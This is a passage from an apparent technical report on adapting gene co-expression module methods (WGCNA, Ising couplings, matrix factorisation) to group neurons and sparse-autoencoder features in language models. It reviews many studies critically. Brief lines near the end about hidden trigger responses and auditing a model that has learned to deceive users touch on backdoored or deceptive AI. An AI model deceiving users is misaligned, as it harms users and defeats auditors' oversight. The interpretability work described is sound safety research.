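WGCNA puts each gene in at most one module. This rule already fits genes with several functions poorly, and it fits neurons in superposition even worse. A gene's functions are often related, whereas a neuron may help represent several unrelated features.

The soft threshold weakens the connections of these shared units. A neuron that carries two independent features equally has a correlation of 0.71 with a neuron devoted to either one. At the usual power of 6, this gives an adjacency of 0.125, compared with 1 between two neurons devoted to the same feature. If the neuron carries four features equally, the correlation is 0.5 and the adjacency is 0.016. The clustering tree will put such a neuron in the module for one of its features more or less by accident, or leave it in the grey group. If most neurons are like this, most of the network ends up in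 the grey group.

Module membership is already a graded score, so a researcher can ignore the hard assignment of each unit to a single module and list the unit under every module where its membership is high, with no extra computation. Matrix factorisation allows modules to overlap from the start.

The other option is to use learned features as the units. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that transcoders relieve the pressure to represent many features in few dimensions. However, one concept can split into several learned features, and one feature can absorb part of what another should represent. *Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs*, which studies such features as graphs, lists duplication as a further problem. Near-duplicate features fire together almost perfectly, so they will form very tight modules that reflect the autoencoder and reveal little about the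 model.

### Signs, zeros and outliers

Gene expression is never negative, so a negative correlation means that one gene is high when the other is low. Activations can be negative, and in many recent models their sign is partly arbitrary. Llama and similar models use gated neurons, whose activation is the product of an "in" value and a gate value passed through a smooth function. Reversing the signs of both a neuron's "in" weights and the vector it adds to the residual stream flips all its activations but leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. A correlation of 0.9 between two gated neurons could therefore have been −0.9. The unsigned network suits these neurons better, because a signed one would join or separate them depending on which signs they happened to get in training.

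Taking the absolute value doesn't remove every difficulty. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope*, a tool for studying gated neurons, that the gate and the in value can each be positive or negative, and that the four resulting combinations sometimes have quite different functions. Two of the combinations produce a positive activation, so a table with one column per neuron merges them. A more careful table would give each neuron four columns.

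Small negative values can also carry information. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) compared models whose activation function cuts off everything below zero with models that use a smooth one. In Pythia 1.4B, which uses a smooth function, certain neurons showed their distinctive pattern below zero. Counting a neuron as firing only when its value is positive would discard that pattern.

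Autoencoder features are never negative and are zero on most inputs. Single-cell data also contains many zeros, which hdWGCNA handles by averaging similar cells, but this method doesn't carry over well to autoencoder features. Averaging cells recovers signal that the measurement missed, whereas a feature's zero usually means that the feature was off. Averaging over many tokens can also make features that were never on at the same time appear to be active together.

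Outliers cause the largest distortions. Suppose a researcher records two independent neurons, each with a standard deviation of 1, on 1,000 tokens. On one further token, both take the value 30. That token adds about 0.9 to the covariance and 0.9 to each variance, so the correlation jumps from 0 to $0.9/1.9 \approx 0.47$. Standardising each neuron first makes no difference, because the Pearson correlation already does that. It is better to leave out the first token of each text, where extreme values often occur, to cap large values, or to correlate ranks. Saelens and colleagues found that outlier-resistant correlations didn't help with gene data, but gene tables seldom contain values 30 standard deviations from the mean.

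### Millions of rows that depend on one another

*Transcriptome-Conditioned Personalized De Novo Drug Generation for AML* (2025) ran WGCNA on 2,000 genes in samples from 173 leukaemia patients. Gene-expression datasets typically have far more genes than samples, as this one does, and the worry is that the sample is too small. With 173 samples, a correlation above about 0.15 is significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 100,000 such correlations among the two million gene pairs.

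Activations have the opposite problem, because a language model can supply unlimited rows. The threshold for a significant correlation is about $1.96/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.002 for a million tokens. Almost every pair of units will pass, because almost any two units share some slight dependence on topic, language or position in the text. A significance test therefore can't distinguish interesting pairs from uninteresting ones.

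The formula also assumes independent rows, but neighbouring tokens are far from independent. A million tokens make up fewer than 2,000 texts of 512 tokens each, and if rows differed only in the topic of their text, the correct threshold would be closer to 0.04. The safest design uses one row per text, as Shilov and colleagues do with the last token. Researchers who want to use every token can estimate uncertainty by resampling whole texts instead of single tokens.

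Neither change establishes how large a correlation must be to count. That requires a baseline that contains the uninteresting dependence. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* correlated neurons across copies of GPT-2 trained from different random initializations, using 100 million tokens. It judged each neuron against random baselines rather than zero, and only 1% to 5% of neurons passed.

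Activation data also has far more columns. The neurons of Llama-3.1-8B form about 105 billion pairs, some 16,000 times as many as the mouse genes, and storing their correlations at four bytes each would take 420 gigabytes. Computing topological overlap and a full clustering tree is infeasible at that size. A common solution is to keep only the strongest links. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) keeps 20 links per unit and then runs a signed version of the Leiden algorithm, which rewards positive links inside a group and penalises negative ones.

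### Content that travels up the layers

A strong correlation between two columns of gene-expression data needs an explanation, even if it is only contamination. In a transformer, such a correlation can be explained by the architecture. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so much of what the stream holds at layer 11 was already there at layer 10.

If each layer adds an independent contribution with a tenth of the variance already present, the same coordinate correlates at $1/\sqrt{1.1} \approx 0.95$ between adjacent layers and at 0.62 between layers ten apart. Clustering the coordinates of all layers together would then mostly group each coordinate with itself at other layers.

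Autoencoder features trained on the residual stream have the same problem, because a feature that enters the stream early can appear in the dictionary of every later layer. This may happen often, since *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu et al., 2026) found components for concepts from the first layer onward. Neurons partly avoid this because they write something new at each layer, but neurons in different layers can read the same feature from the stream and so fire together without influencing one another.

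The simplest fix is to find modules within each layer and compare the groupings afterwards. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* does this with normalised mutual information, which measures how much one grouping reveals about another. But modules found this way can't contain a computation that spans several layers, and the circuits most relevant to misbehaviour probably span several. Another fix is to use units that describe what a layer adds to the stream rather than what the stream contains. Transcoder features do this for the MLPs. Cross-layer transcoders also let one feature write to several later layers, so researchers don't have to count its copies as separate units.

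### Labels and experiments

Biologists built Gene Ontology, the usual basis for the enrichment test, over decades from experiments unrelated to any particular co-expression study. Units have no such database. The nearest equivalent is Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with short labels. For example, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gave one feature from layer 18 of Gemma 3 27B the label "latent heat".

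Labels like this make a weak enrichment test. A language model typically writes them from the texts that activate a feature most strongly. If a researcher groups features because they are active on the same texts, those features will tend to receive similar labels, and the module will look enriched whether or not its members do anything together. The test would be partly circular, as it would be if biologists had inferred every gene's function from its expression profile. Labels based on a feature's effect on the output, or written from a separate set of texts, would be more independent of a co-activation module.

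Experiments are much easier to run on neural networks than on organisms. Disabling a gene takes laboratory work, and the altered organism then grows up differently in many ways. After ablating a module, a researcher can rerun the network on exactly the same input with nothing else changed, and can do the same with hundreds of random groups of the same size for comparison. Researchers can therefore rely much less on enrichment than gene studies do, and more on ablation, which is better evidence about causes.

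### Concepts on curves and surfaces

The repairs so far rely heavily on sparse-autoencoder features, which rest on the assumption that each concept corresponds to one direction in activation space, with more of the concept meaning a larger value along it. Many concepts don't seem to work this way. For example, the activations for the days of the week form a cycle, as the days themselves do. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to autoencoder features when a concept lies on a manifold, such as a curve or surface.

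They first showed that such shapes exist in Llama-3.1-8B. They filled templates such as "They are {age} years old" with many values, recorded the activation at the last token in layer 19, and plotted the activations along their main directions of variation. Ages and temperatures lay along lines, days of the week around a circle, years along a helix and colours on a bowl-shaped surface. To check that the model uses these shapes, they moved activations step by step along them. Moving along the temperature line smoothly changed the probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot".

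An autoencoder could represent a circle with two features whose values vary from day to day, because a circle lies in a plane and two directions span a plane. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. They prove that it happens when the autoencoder reconstructs the shape well, some group of $k$ features spans exactly the space containing the shape, and the overlap between any two feature directions stays within a limit of $1/(2k-1)$. For a circle, $k = 2$ and the limit is one third. The proof assumes an idealised procedure that chooses features optimally, which real encoders may not do.

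The alternative is tiling, in which each feature covers a patch of the shape. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms. In shattering, the patches hardly overlap, so there might be a Monday feature, a Tuesday feature and so on. In dilution, several redundant features cover every patch, and the set of active features changes gradually along the shape.

| Regime | Size of the group | Active on any one day | Pairs of features |
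|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | As small as the shape allows | All of them | Fire together |
| Shattering | Large | One or very few | Exclude each other |
| Dilution | Large | An overlapping subset | Mixed |

To see when each regime occurs, they built artificial data from 48 known shapes (circles, spheres, Möbius strips and others) in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was a sum of points from four of the shapes. They trained autoencoders with 512 features on two million data points and varied how many features could be active at once. The autoencoders captured the shapes best with about four active features. With fewer, unrelated shapes had to share features, and with many more, the representation became diluted.

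Real autoencoders were diluted, meaning they spread each shape over more features than it had dimensions. The researchers trained five kinds on Llama's layer 19 and measured how well a limited number of features could rebuild each shape. Quality kept rising as they allowed more features, well past the number of dimensions the shape needed. To represent calendar years, most autoencoders used some features for the last digit, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations learned different individual features, but they gave points on the same shape very similar coordinates. If that holds generally, a module that covers a whole shape could be more reproducible than any single feature in it.

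### Why covariance misgroups the features of a shape

A module-finding method should group all the features for days of the week, but clustering by correlation often fails to do this. As with genes, a shared cause, here perhaps the topic of the text, can make unconnected features rise and fall together. Features that fire nearly everywhere also co-occur with every other feature.

The other reason is arithmetic. Features that exclude each other are strongly related, but if both are rare, their correlation is close to zero. Suppose each fires on a fraction $p$ of inputs and they never fire together. Their correlation is

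$$r = \frac{0 - p^2}{p(1-p)} = -\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which for $p = 0.01$ is about −0.01, and no rare pair can go lower. Raised to the sixth power, it vanishes. A Monday feature and a Tuesday feature would look as unrelated as any two features chosen at random.

Comparing feature directions, usually by cosine similarity, doesn't solve the problem, because two features that together capture a circle may be at right angles, and features that cover neighbouring patches may also point in different directions.

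### The Ising model

Bhalla and colleagues turned instead to the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. They reduce each feature to on or off, writing $s_i = +1$ if feature $i$ is active on an input and $-1$ if not, and fit

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires on its own, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ accounts for the direct link between features $i$ and $j$. If the model fits, $J_{ij}$ is zero exactly when the two features are independent given the state of all the others. A shared topic no longer creates a link between them if other features in the model track that topic.

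The formula is easier to read as a prediction for one feature. Given the states of the rest, the log-odds that feature $i$ is on are

$$\log \frac{P(s_i = +1 \mid \text{rest})}{P(s_i = -1 \mid \text{rest})} = 2h_i + 2\sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij} s_j$$

Switching feature $j$ from off to on therefore changes the log-odds by $4J_{ij}$. Suppose two features each fire on 1% of inputs, and fire together a tenth as often as chance would predict. Their correlation is only −0.009, but their coupling, considering only this pair, is about −0.58, because the odds of one firing are roughly ten times lower when the other is on. In a million inputs, they would fire together about 10 times, compared with 100 by chance. With 173 samples, we would expect no joint firings in either case and could not detect the exclusion, so the huge number of rows in activation data is an advantage here.

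Computing the probability directly would require summing over every possible on-off pattern, which is infeasible for thousands of features. The researchers instead fit the model to predict each feature from the others, a standard shortcut called pseudo-likelihood, with a penalty against spurious couplings. They then run the Louvain algorithm on the absolute values $|J_{ij}|$, so that strong exclusion between features counts as much as strong cooperation. Finally, they check that each group's activity varies mainly along a few directions, as it should if the group represents a low-dimensional shape.

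On the artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes, and decoding from each group's features reconstructed that shape. The couplings separated the shapes most cleanly with 8 to 16 active features, which is above the range where capture was best.

For Llama, the researchers compared five ways to measure similarity on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one feature fires given that another does) separated the three concepts most cleanly, while Pearson correlation and the cosine between feature directions failed to separate them. The test was small, and the simpler conditional measure did about as well as the Ising model, so the results are stronger evidence against Pearson correlation than for the Ising model.

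The full procedure, on an autoencoder with 32,768 features, recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. The political-bias group comes from texts with different political slants, so it shows that the model represents slant in what it reads, but it isn't evidence of bias in what the model writes. The steering experiments moved activations along shapes the researchers already knew, so they don't show that the groups found by the Ising method cause anything.

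Bhalla and colleagues caution that features with mixed roles make the couplings less clear. They also found that real autoencoders fall in the dilution regime, which gives less distinct groups than capture or shattering. They call grouping features after the fact a workaround.

Other evidence on the geometry is mixed. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) clusters features of Gemma 2 2B that fire in the same documents and finds that features in the same cluster also tend to have similar directions. *Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs* predicts each feature from all the others and keeps only the links that survive a penalty. Its result is closer to that of Bhalla and colleagues, with small, stable modules that match the cosine similarities only weakly. The results are compatible if directions reflect broad subject areas, such as code or mathematics, while the fine structure within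 a concept appears only in which features fire together.

A more radical repair is to train the autoencoder with grouped directions from the start. Block-sparse featurizers replace single directions with blocks of directions that switch on together, so one block could hold a whole circle. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, note that blocks can keep a concept together but don't ensure it, and cite earlier tests in which known factors still split across blocks. Their method, tested on an image model, uses labelled objects to guide the training. It made the blocks more coherent, but part of the appeal of an unsupervised search is that it doesn't need labels.

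### Are activation networks scale-free?

The usual rule for choosing $\beta$ assumes a scale-free network, which was already doubtful for genes. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (Deng and Jin, 2026) offers the most direct evidence on whether this assumption holds for activations. Deng and Jin built a co-activation network for each layer of two small models, Gemma 3 270M and 1B, using 16,384 transcoder features per layer and a million tokens of educational web text. Both models showed scale-free hubs, dense communities and short paths between features, at values similar to those reported for the brain's cortex. Building a separate network for each layer also keeps the residual stream from linking features to their own copies in other layers.

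The usual rule for choosing $\beta$ would seem to work on such data, but the hubs are harder to interpret because they may come from the text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes that words in natural language form a scale-free network when linked by co-occurrence. A model with features for words and phrases could show the same pattern without being organised that way itself.

Differences in firing rate are another possible source of hubs. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a few features fire far more often than the rest. A feature that fires on 20% of tokens will coincide with an unrelated feature that fires on 1% about 2,000 times in a million tokens. If a network is built by counting how often features fire together, frequent features become hubs regardless of their function. A biologist would study hub genes first,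 but the hubs here might be features for punctuation.

The same work shows that data can pass the standard test of fit while clearly departing from a power law. The mean squared activations of the features fit a power law with an $R^2$ between 0.74 and 0.86, although the tail fell off clearly faster. The top of that range would pass the cutoff of 0.8 used in the hdWGCNA tutorial.

*A Path Already Walked* (2026), a workshop paper on applying network neuroscience to transformers, recommends that reports of short paths and dense clusters compare the network with random networks of the same density. For hubs, a useful control would be to shuffle each feature's firings across tokens, which keeps the firing rates but destroys any real coordination. If the hubs remain after the shuffle, they come from the firing rates.

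For module discovery, a scale-free fit is a convenient way to pick $\beta$, but it does not show that the value is right. A researcher can instead try several values of $\beta$ and keep the modules that appear for most of them, or drop the soft threshold and keep a fixed number of the strongest links per unit.

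## What modules appear when units are grouped by firing together?

Researchers grouped the units of neural networks long before large language models existed, usually in small networks and usually from the weights. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (2017) adapted community detection to group units whose links follow similar patterns. Most community detection algorithms instead look for groups with many links inside them and few between them, which fails in a layered network because units in the same layer have no links to each other. A follow-up, *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), tested the method on data with a known answer, generated as if by three independent networks with two hidden layers of 15 units each. Applied to a single network trained on all the data, the method recovered three groups that matched the originals.

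*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) and its successor, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), treated the weights as a graph and measured how cleanly it splits. Both used spectral clustering, which gives each unit a position computed from the graph's links and then groups units that lie close together. The score is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{c} \frac{w_c}{d_c}$$

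Here $w_c$ is the total weight of the links that leave group $c$, and $d_c$ is the summed connectivity of its members. The n-cut is 0 if no link leaves any group. The 2021 paper split each network into 12 groups and compared its n-cut with those of 50 copies with each layer's weights shuffled. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights, so a lower n-cut in the trained network must come from how training arranged them.

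Weights show which units can influence each other, but not which ones do on real inputs. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, 2022) clustered the hidden units of small, fully connected networks by their activity and compared two families of similarity measures. Upstream measures compare how two units respond to changes in the input, and downstream measures compare how changes in the units affect the output. Measures usually agreed on the clusters within a family, but agreed very little across families. Co-activation is an upstream measure and attribution is a downstream one. If this result carries over to transformers, units that fire together will often not push the output in the same direction.

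*Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a post from a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, looked for modules in two of Meta's OPT models, with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Graphs of weights were a poor fit because the attention half of a layer has no graph of fixed size, so the researchers ran ten texts through the models (four news articles, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code) and compared the hidden states at each layer. In some layers, texts of the same kind had similar hidden states, but the news articles showed little similarity. The researchers found no strong evidence for or against modules. For future work, they proposed testing for a code-writing module by removing everything else from the model and checking whether it continues a passage of Shakespeare with code.

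### Rare-token neurons

Among recent studies of language models, *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) is the closest match to the gene recipe. It examines how neurons in the final MLP layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models affect the prediction of rare words. Liu, Wang and Li replaced each neuron's activation with its average over many texts and measured how much the model's prediction error changed on rare English words. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, about 1.7% of the neurons had far more influence than the rest, and 87.4% had almost none. Some of the most influential neurons, which they called rare-token neurons, raise the probability of rare words, and others lower it.

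They then computed the Pearson correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between the activations of every pair of these neurons, turned it into a distance,

$$D_{ij} = 1 - |\rho_{ij}|$$

and ran hierarchical clustering. The plan was to cut the tree at a distance of 0.5 and count the clusters. Many clusters would mean that the neurons divide into smaller modules, and few would mean that they act together.

Unlike WGCNA, this method uses the absolute correlation without a soft threshold, and it has no topological overlap, so shared neighbours play no role. It joins the groups whose merger adds least to the variation within groups, whereas WGCNA joins those with the smallest average distance between them. A more important difference is that the researchers selected the neurons by their effect before clustering them, so the clusters could describe only neurons already known to matter for rare words. Gao and colleagues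 made the same choice when they kept only genes that differed between tumours and normal tissue.

Liu and colleagues report the average correlation within groups of 50 neurons, but not how many clusters they found. In Pythia-410M, the average was 0.036 among neurons that raise the probability of rare words and 0.052 among those that lower it, compared with 0.007 among random neurons. In the smallest GPT-2, the corresponding figures were nearly identical, at 0.017, 0.019 and 0.017. In GPT-2 Large, both groups of rare-word neurons were slightly less correlated than random neurons.

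These correlations are far too small for WGCNA, because at its usual power of 6, a correlation of 0.05 gives an adjacency of about 0.00000002. Few pairs can have reached the 0.5 cutoff either, although averaging can hide a few strong pairs and lets positive and negative correlations cancel. The paper's text describes the co-activation as strong because cosine similarity is 0.41 within the groups and 0.03 among random neurons. Unlike correlation, cosine similarity doesn't subtract each neuron's average activation, which may explain part of the gap between the two measures.

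*No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) tested whether rare-token neurons form clusters. Liu linked the neurons by their correlations over 1,000 contexts, dropped links weaker than 0.1, and ran the Louvain algorithm 100 times, keeping the grouping with the highest modularity. The controls were 100 random groups of neurons of the same size. *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) repeated the analysis with a narrower definition of rare words and with mutual information instead of correlation.

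| Similarity | Model | Modularity, rare-token neurons | Modularity, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Pythia 410M | 0.05 (raise), 0.03 (lower) | 0.04 |
| Correlation | GPT-2 1.5B | 0.11 (raise), 0.07 (lower) | 0.09 |
| Mutual information | Pythia 1B | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Mutual information | Pythia 1.4B | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Mutual information | Pythia 2.8B | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Mutual information | GPT-2 774M | 0.31 | 0.19 |
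| Mutual information | GPT-2 1.5B | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Both papers conclude that rare-token neurons do not form modules. The first set of numbers supports this, since the differences are tiny and none is significant. The second set supports it much less, because modularity was higher for rare-token neurons in all five models and roughly double in three. Liu and colleagues reach their conclusion because only the Pythia 2.8B result is statistically significant. But if there were no real difference and the models were independent, all five results would point this way about 3% of the time. The paper's text and table also give different sizes for the first two Pythia models.

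Low modularity could mean either that the rare-token neurons have no structure or that they form one cohesive module, because modularity within a selected group measures whether the group splits into parts. If all the rare-token neurons formed a single tight module, the best grouping would put them all together, and its modularity would be $1 - 1 = 0$ because a single group contains all the links. The other measurements suggest some cohesion, since the activity of rare-token neurons varied along fewer directions than that of random neurons in all five models. A better test would cluster the whole layer and check whether the rare-token neurons end up in the same module.

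### Grouping neurons and texts together

The method of Yu and colleagues, which assigns neurons and texts to modules at the same time, starts from the whole network and doesn't select neurons by effect. Its table holds one number for each neuron and text, the average size of the neuron's standardised activation over all the tokens. A grouping $F$ into $K$ modules, each with a set of neurons $U_k$ and a set of texts $S_k$, receives the score

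$$\mathcal{L}(F) = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_k \sum_{i \in U_k,\, j \in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|}}_{\text{average activation inside modules}} \times \underbrace{\frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}}_{\text{balance}}$$

We can score groupings of the small table of sums and German phrases from the start of this report, skipping the standardisation. Putting units 1 and 3 with the sums and units 2 and 4 with the German phrases gives an average activation of 0.79 inside the modules. Each module has four cells (two units by two texts), so the balance is 4 and the score is 3.15. Moving unit 3 to the German module lowers the average activation to 0.59, the balance to 3 and the score to 1.76.

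The balance term, which penalises tiny modules, also makes narrow behaviours hard to isolate. It is a harmonic mean of the module sizes, so it can never exceed $K$ times the smallest one, however large the others are. Suppose a hidden trigger response used 10 neurons and appeared in 5 texts. Its module would have 50 cells, which would cap the balance at 500 if there were ten modules. The ten modules that Yu and colleagues found in Qwen2.5 7B have a balance of about 36 million. The algorithm would therefore enlarge the trigger's module until the original neurons were a tiny minority.

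Yu and colleagues compared their algorithm with five standard clustering methods. With ten modules in the 7B model, it scored 25.2 million and the best alternative scored 16.9 million. This gap was expected, because the alternatives do not try to maximise the score. As a more independent test, they computed the average activation of each module on each text, much like a module eigengene, and trained a simple classifier to predict the text's task category from these averages. There were seven categories, such as coding, translation and writing, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

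| Number of modules (Qwen2.5 7B) | Yu and colleagues | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 75.4% | 73.4% |
| 15 | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 79.9% |

The advantage is modest with ten or more modules. The comparison also lacks a control with random groups of neurons. Averages over random groups might carry a lot of information about coding and translation too, because such different texts produce different activations almost everywhere in a network.

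Each module's name comes from a language model's summaries of the texts that activated it most. As the number of modules, $K$, grew, they split in sensible ways. A module for algorithmic programming at $K = 10$ became separate modules at $K = 20$, including one for code analysis and debugging and one for software and system programming. A general writing module split into creative, formal and professional writing. The neurons for information retrieval were mostly in the early layers, while mathematics and code relied more on later ones.

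The main paper reports no ablation of the modules, so it does not show whether the model needs the "mathematics" module to do mathematics.

### Factorising neuron activations

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, used matrix factorisation, which did best in the gene benchmark of Saelens and colleagues and lets a unit belong to several groups. They recorded the activations of one MLP layer on many tokens and factorised the table:

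$$A \approx Z Y, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each row of $A$ holds one neuron's activations, and each column corresponds to a token. Each column of $Z$ gives the weights of the neurons in one group, and the matching row of $Y$ gives that group's strength on every token. The method is semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, which allows negative numbers in $A$ and $Z$ because activations can be negative, and requires only $Y$ to be non-negative.

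The algorithm starts from random matrices and updates $Z$ and $Y$ in turn to reduce the error. It keeps only the largest weights in each column of $Z$ and sets the others to zero, so that each group contains few neurons. Adding up the neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by its weight in the group, gives the direction in which the group pushes the residual stream. The researchers can therefore amplify a group and see what the model writes.

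They applied the method to layers of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, looking for 100 to 400 groups per layer. Some groups responded to something as narrow as the word "resonate", and others to something as broad as historical documentation. GPT-4o mini described the texts on which each group was strongest. To check these descriptions, they had it write five new sentences that fit each one and five neutral sentences. More than 75% of the groups matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones. The groups did about as well as large published sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, and better than small autoencoders trained on the same data with the same number of features.

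The researchers also tested steering by giving the model the words "I think that", amplifying a group and letting the model continue. They tried seven strengths in each direction, with eight continuations per setting, for 112 per group. GPT-4o mini scored each continuation from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency, and the researchers kept each group's best result.

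They compared the groups with autoencoder features and with a supervised baseline, difference-in-means. For each concept, this baseline takes the difference between the average activations on 72 sentences that express it and on 72 that do not. The factorisation beat the autoencoders at every layer tested. In the detailed results it often matched or exceeded difference-in-means, though they say in the abstract simply that it outperformed the baseline.

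An unsupervised method kept up with a supervised one, which is encouraging for module discovery, but the comparison has limits. The test concepts came from what the unsupervised methods had already found, whereas a developer looking for a particular misbehaviour can't be sure these methods will find it. The supervised baseline learned from short sentences written by a language model, and Shafran and colleagues suspect that unrelated concepts in those sentences add noise to the averages, particularly in early layers. The scores also depend on an automated judge, although its ratings correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on 50 examples.

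The factorisation also shows how groups overlap. Shafran and colleagues ran it on sentences about units of time and found a group of neurons for each day of the week. The seven groups shared a core of neurons, and each also had neurons exclusive to it. In GPT-2 Large, they amplified the core and each day's exclusive neurons separately and measured the change in the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Sunday's exclusive neurons raised the logit of "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered those of the other days by 0.4 to 2.0.

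The separation was less clean for some other days. Thursday's neurons also raised "Wednesday" slightly, and Tuesday's raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5, though they lowered the other days by 2.2 to 3.3. The broad pattern is still a strong argument against methods that put each unit in only one module. Such a method would have to assign the shared core to one day's module, to a separate "weekday" module or to none. Ablating the "Monday" module could therefore miss most of the neurons that promote "Monday", or remove all the other days too.

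The dataset for this experiment contained only sentences about time, which probably made the day groups much easier to find. Amplifying a group shows what effects it can have, but not whether the model relies on it in ordinary use. Shafran and colleagues have not tried more than 400 groups per layer and say that thousands would take further engineering. They also analyse one layer at a time, which splits up any computation that spans several layers.

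### Groups of autoencoder features

Deng and colleagues group units across layers. Their units are sparse-autoencoder features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features per layer. The method needs only one prompt to find a set of groups:

1. At each layer, keep every feature that is among the five most active on at least one token of the prompt.
2. Compute the Pearson correlation across the prompt's tokens between features in adjacent layers, and link two features if it exceeds 0.9.
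3. Drop features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large collection of text, since they are too general to interpret.
4. Treat every set of connected features as a group, which Deng and colleagues call a component.

A single prompt has few tokens, so the correlation threshold is easier to pass than it seems. Two features that each fire only on the word "China" have a correlation of exactly 1, however strongly each one fires. The method therefore links features in neighbouring layers largely because they fire on the same words of the prompt. Since the features come from the residual stream, a component may consist mostly of the same information copied from one layer to the next.

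The researchers used three kinds of task, each combining a concept with a relation. The model had to give the capital, currency or language of ten countries, translate eleven English words into Spanish, French or German, and transform eight verbs, for example into the past tense. The researchers used prompts with worked examples to find the components, then ablated each component and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Usually, two or three components had much more effect than the rest. When they ablated the China component on a prompt about China's capital, the probability of "Beijing" fell from 97% to almost nothing, and the top prediction became another capital, "Madrid", at 39%.

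The main test was to replace one component with another. On a question about China's currency, the researchers ablated the components for China and currency and amplified those for Nigeria and capital cities. The model's top answer became "Abuja", Nigeria's capital, with a probability of 70%. Deng and colleagues ran this test for many combinations and counted how often the model gave the answer that the amplified components called for:

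| Task | Replace the concept | Replace the relation | Replace both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For country facts, replacing only the single most influential feature succeeded 83%, 83% and 75% of the time, so the full components were clearly better. This might be because a concept is spread over many features that do different things, or because ablating a feature in one layer leaves its copies in other layers intact. An additional experiment on translation used transcoder features, for which copies are less of a problem, and the success rate was only about 27%. The two kinds of features also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

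The method almost never worked when the target was a verb's synonym, antonym or past tense. When Deng and colleagues amplified the component for "sink" to obtain its past tense, the model sometimes gave "sought" or "slid", so the component may have represented words that begin with "s". They think attention heads may handle these relations better than groups of features do.

Ablating the components for one ability sometimes damaged unrelated abilities. Accuracy on country facts stayed at 100% after ablating the translation components, and ablating the country-fact components left translation accuracy at 93%. Ablating the verb components did more damage, reducing accuracy to 73% on country facts and 64% on translation.

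The grouping is automatic, but choosing the groups that represent "China" or "capital city" was partly manual. Deng and colleagues first tried reading the features' labels on Neuronpedia, but none of the labels in the components for Spain mentioned Spain. For country facts, they then chose the components whose ablation changed the answers in the most sensible way. For the other tasks, they combined several influential components. Choosing components by their effect and then testing their effect is partly circular. The steering tests used differently worded prompts without worked examples, which partly guards against this. They did not compare the components with random groups of features of the same size. They suggest that a simple algorithm could replace the manual step by keeping the most influential features shared by all the prompts about a concept.

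This problem would be harder for an auditor looking for an undesired behaviour. With countries, the researchers knew there should be a component for China and what removing it should do. If a model had learned to deceive users in some unknown circumstance, the auditor wouldn't know which component to look for or how removing it should change the output.

### What correlations reveal about a text

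In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) also compute correlations between units, but do not divide the units into modules. Their method, graph probing, computes the correlation between every pair of units in a layer over the tokens of a single text, which is 256 to 1,024 tokens long. This gives one table of correlations per text, whereas WGCNA builds one table from all the samples. They then train probes on the per-text tables to test how much information the correlations carry.

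The first target was perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For GPT-2, Pythia 160M and Qwen2.5 0.5B, probes trained on correlations explained 85% to 91% of the variation in perplexity between texts, while probes trained on activations explained 39% to 43%. The result also held for larger models, up to 14 billion parameters. Keeping only the strongest 1% of the links between units still explained more than 60%. However, some of the advantage of the correlation probes may come simply from having much more input, since a layer with 768 units has about 295,000 pairs.

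Zheng and colleagues call their units neurons, but they are coordinates of the hidden state, whose axes are arbitrary, a problem MLP neurons mostly avoid. This may help explain their most striking result. Nearly 40 of the 50 hubs, the coordinates with the strongest total correlations, were the same on every text they tried. They then zeroed 1% of the coordinates in a middle layer of each of five Qwen2.5 models and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing random coordinates reduced accuracy by less than 1%, while removing the hubs reduced it by 45% in the smallest model and 70% in the largest. Removing the most active coordinates also hurt accuracy, but less than removing the hubs.

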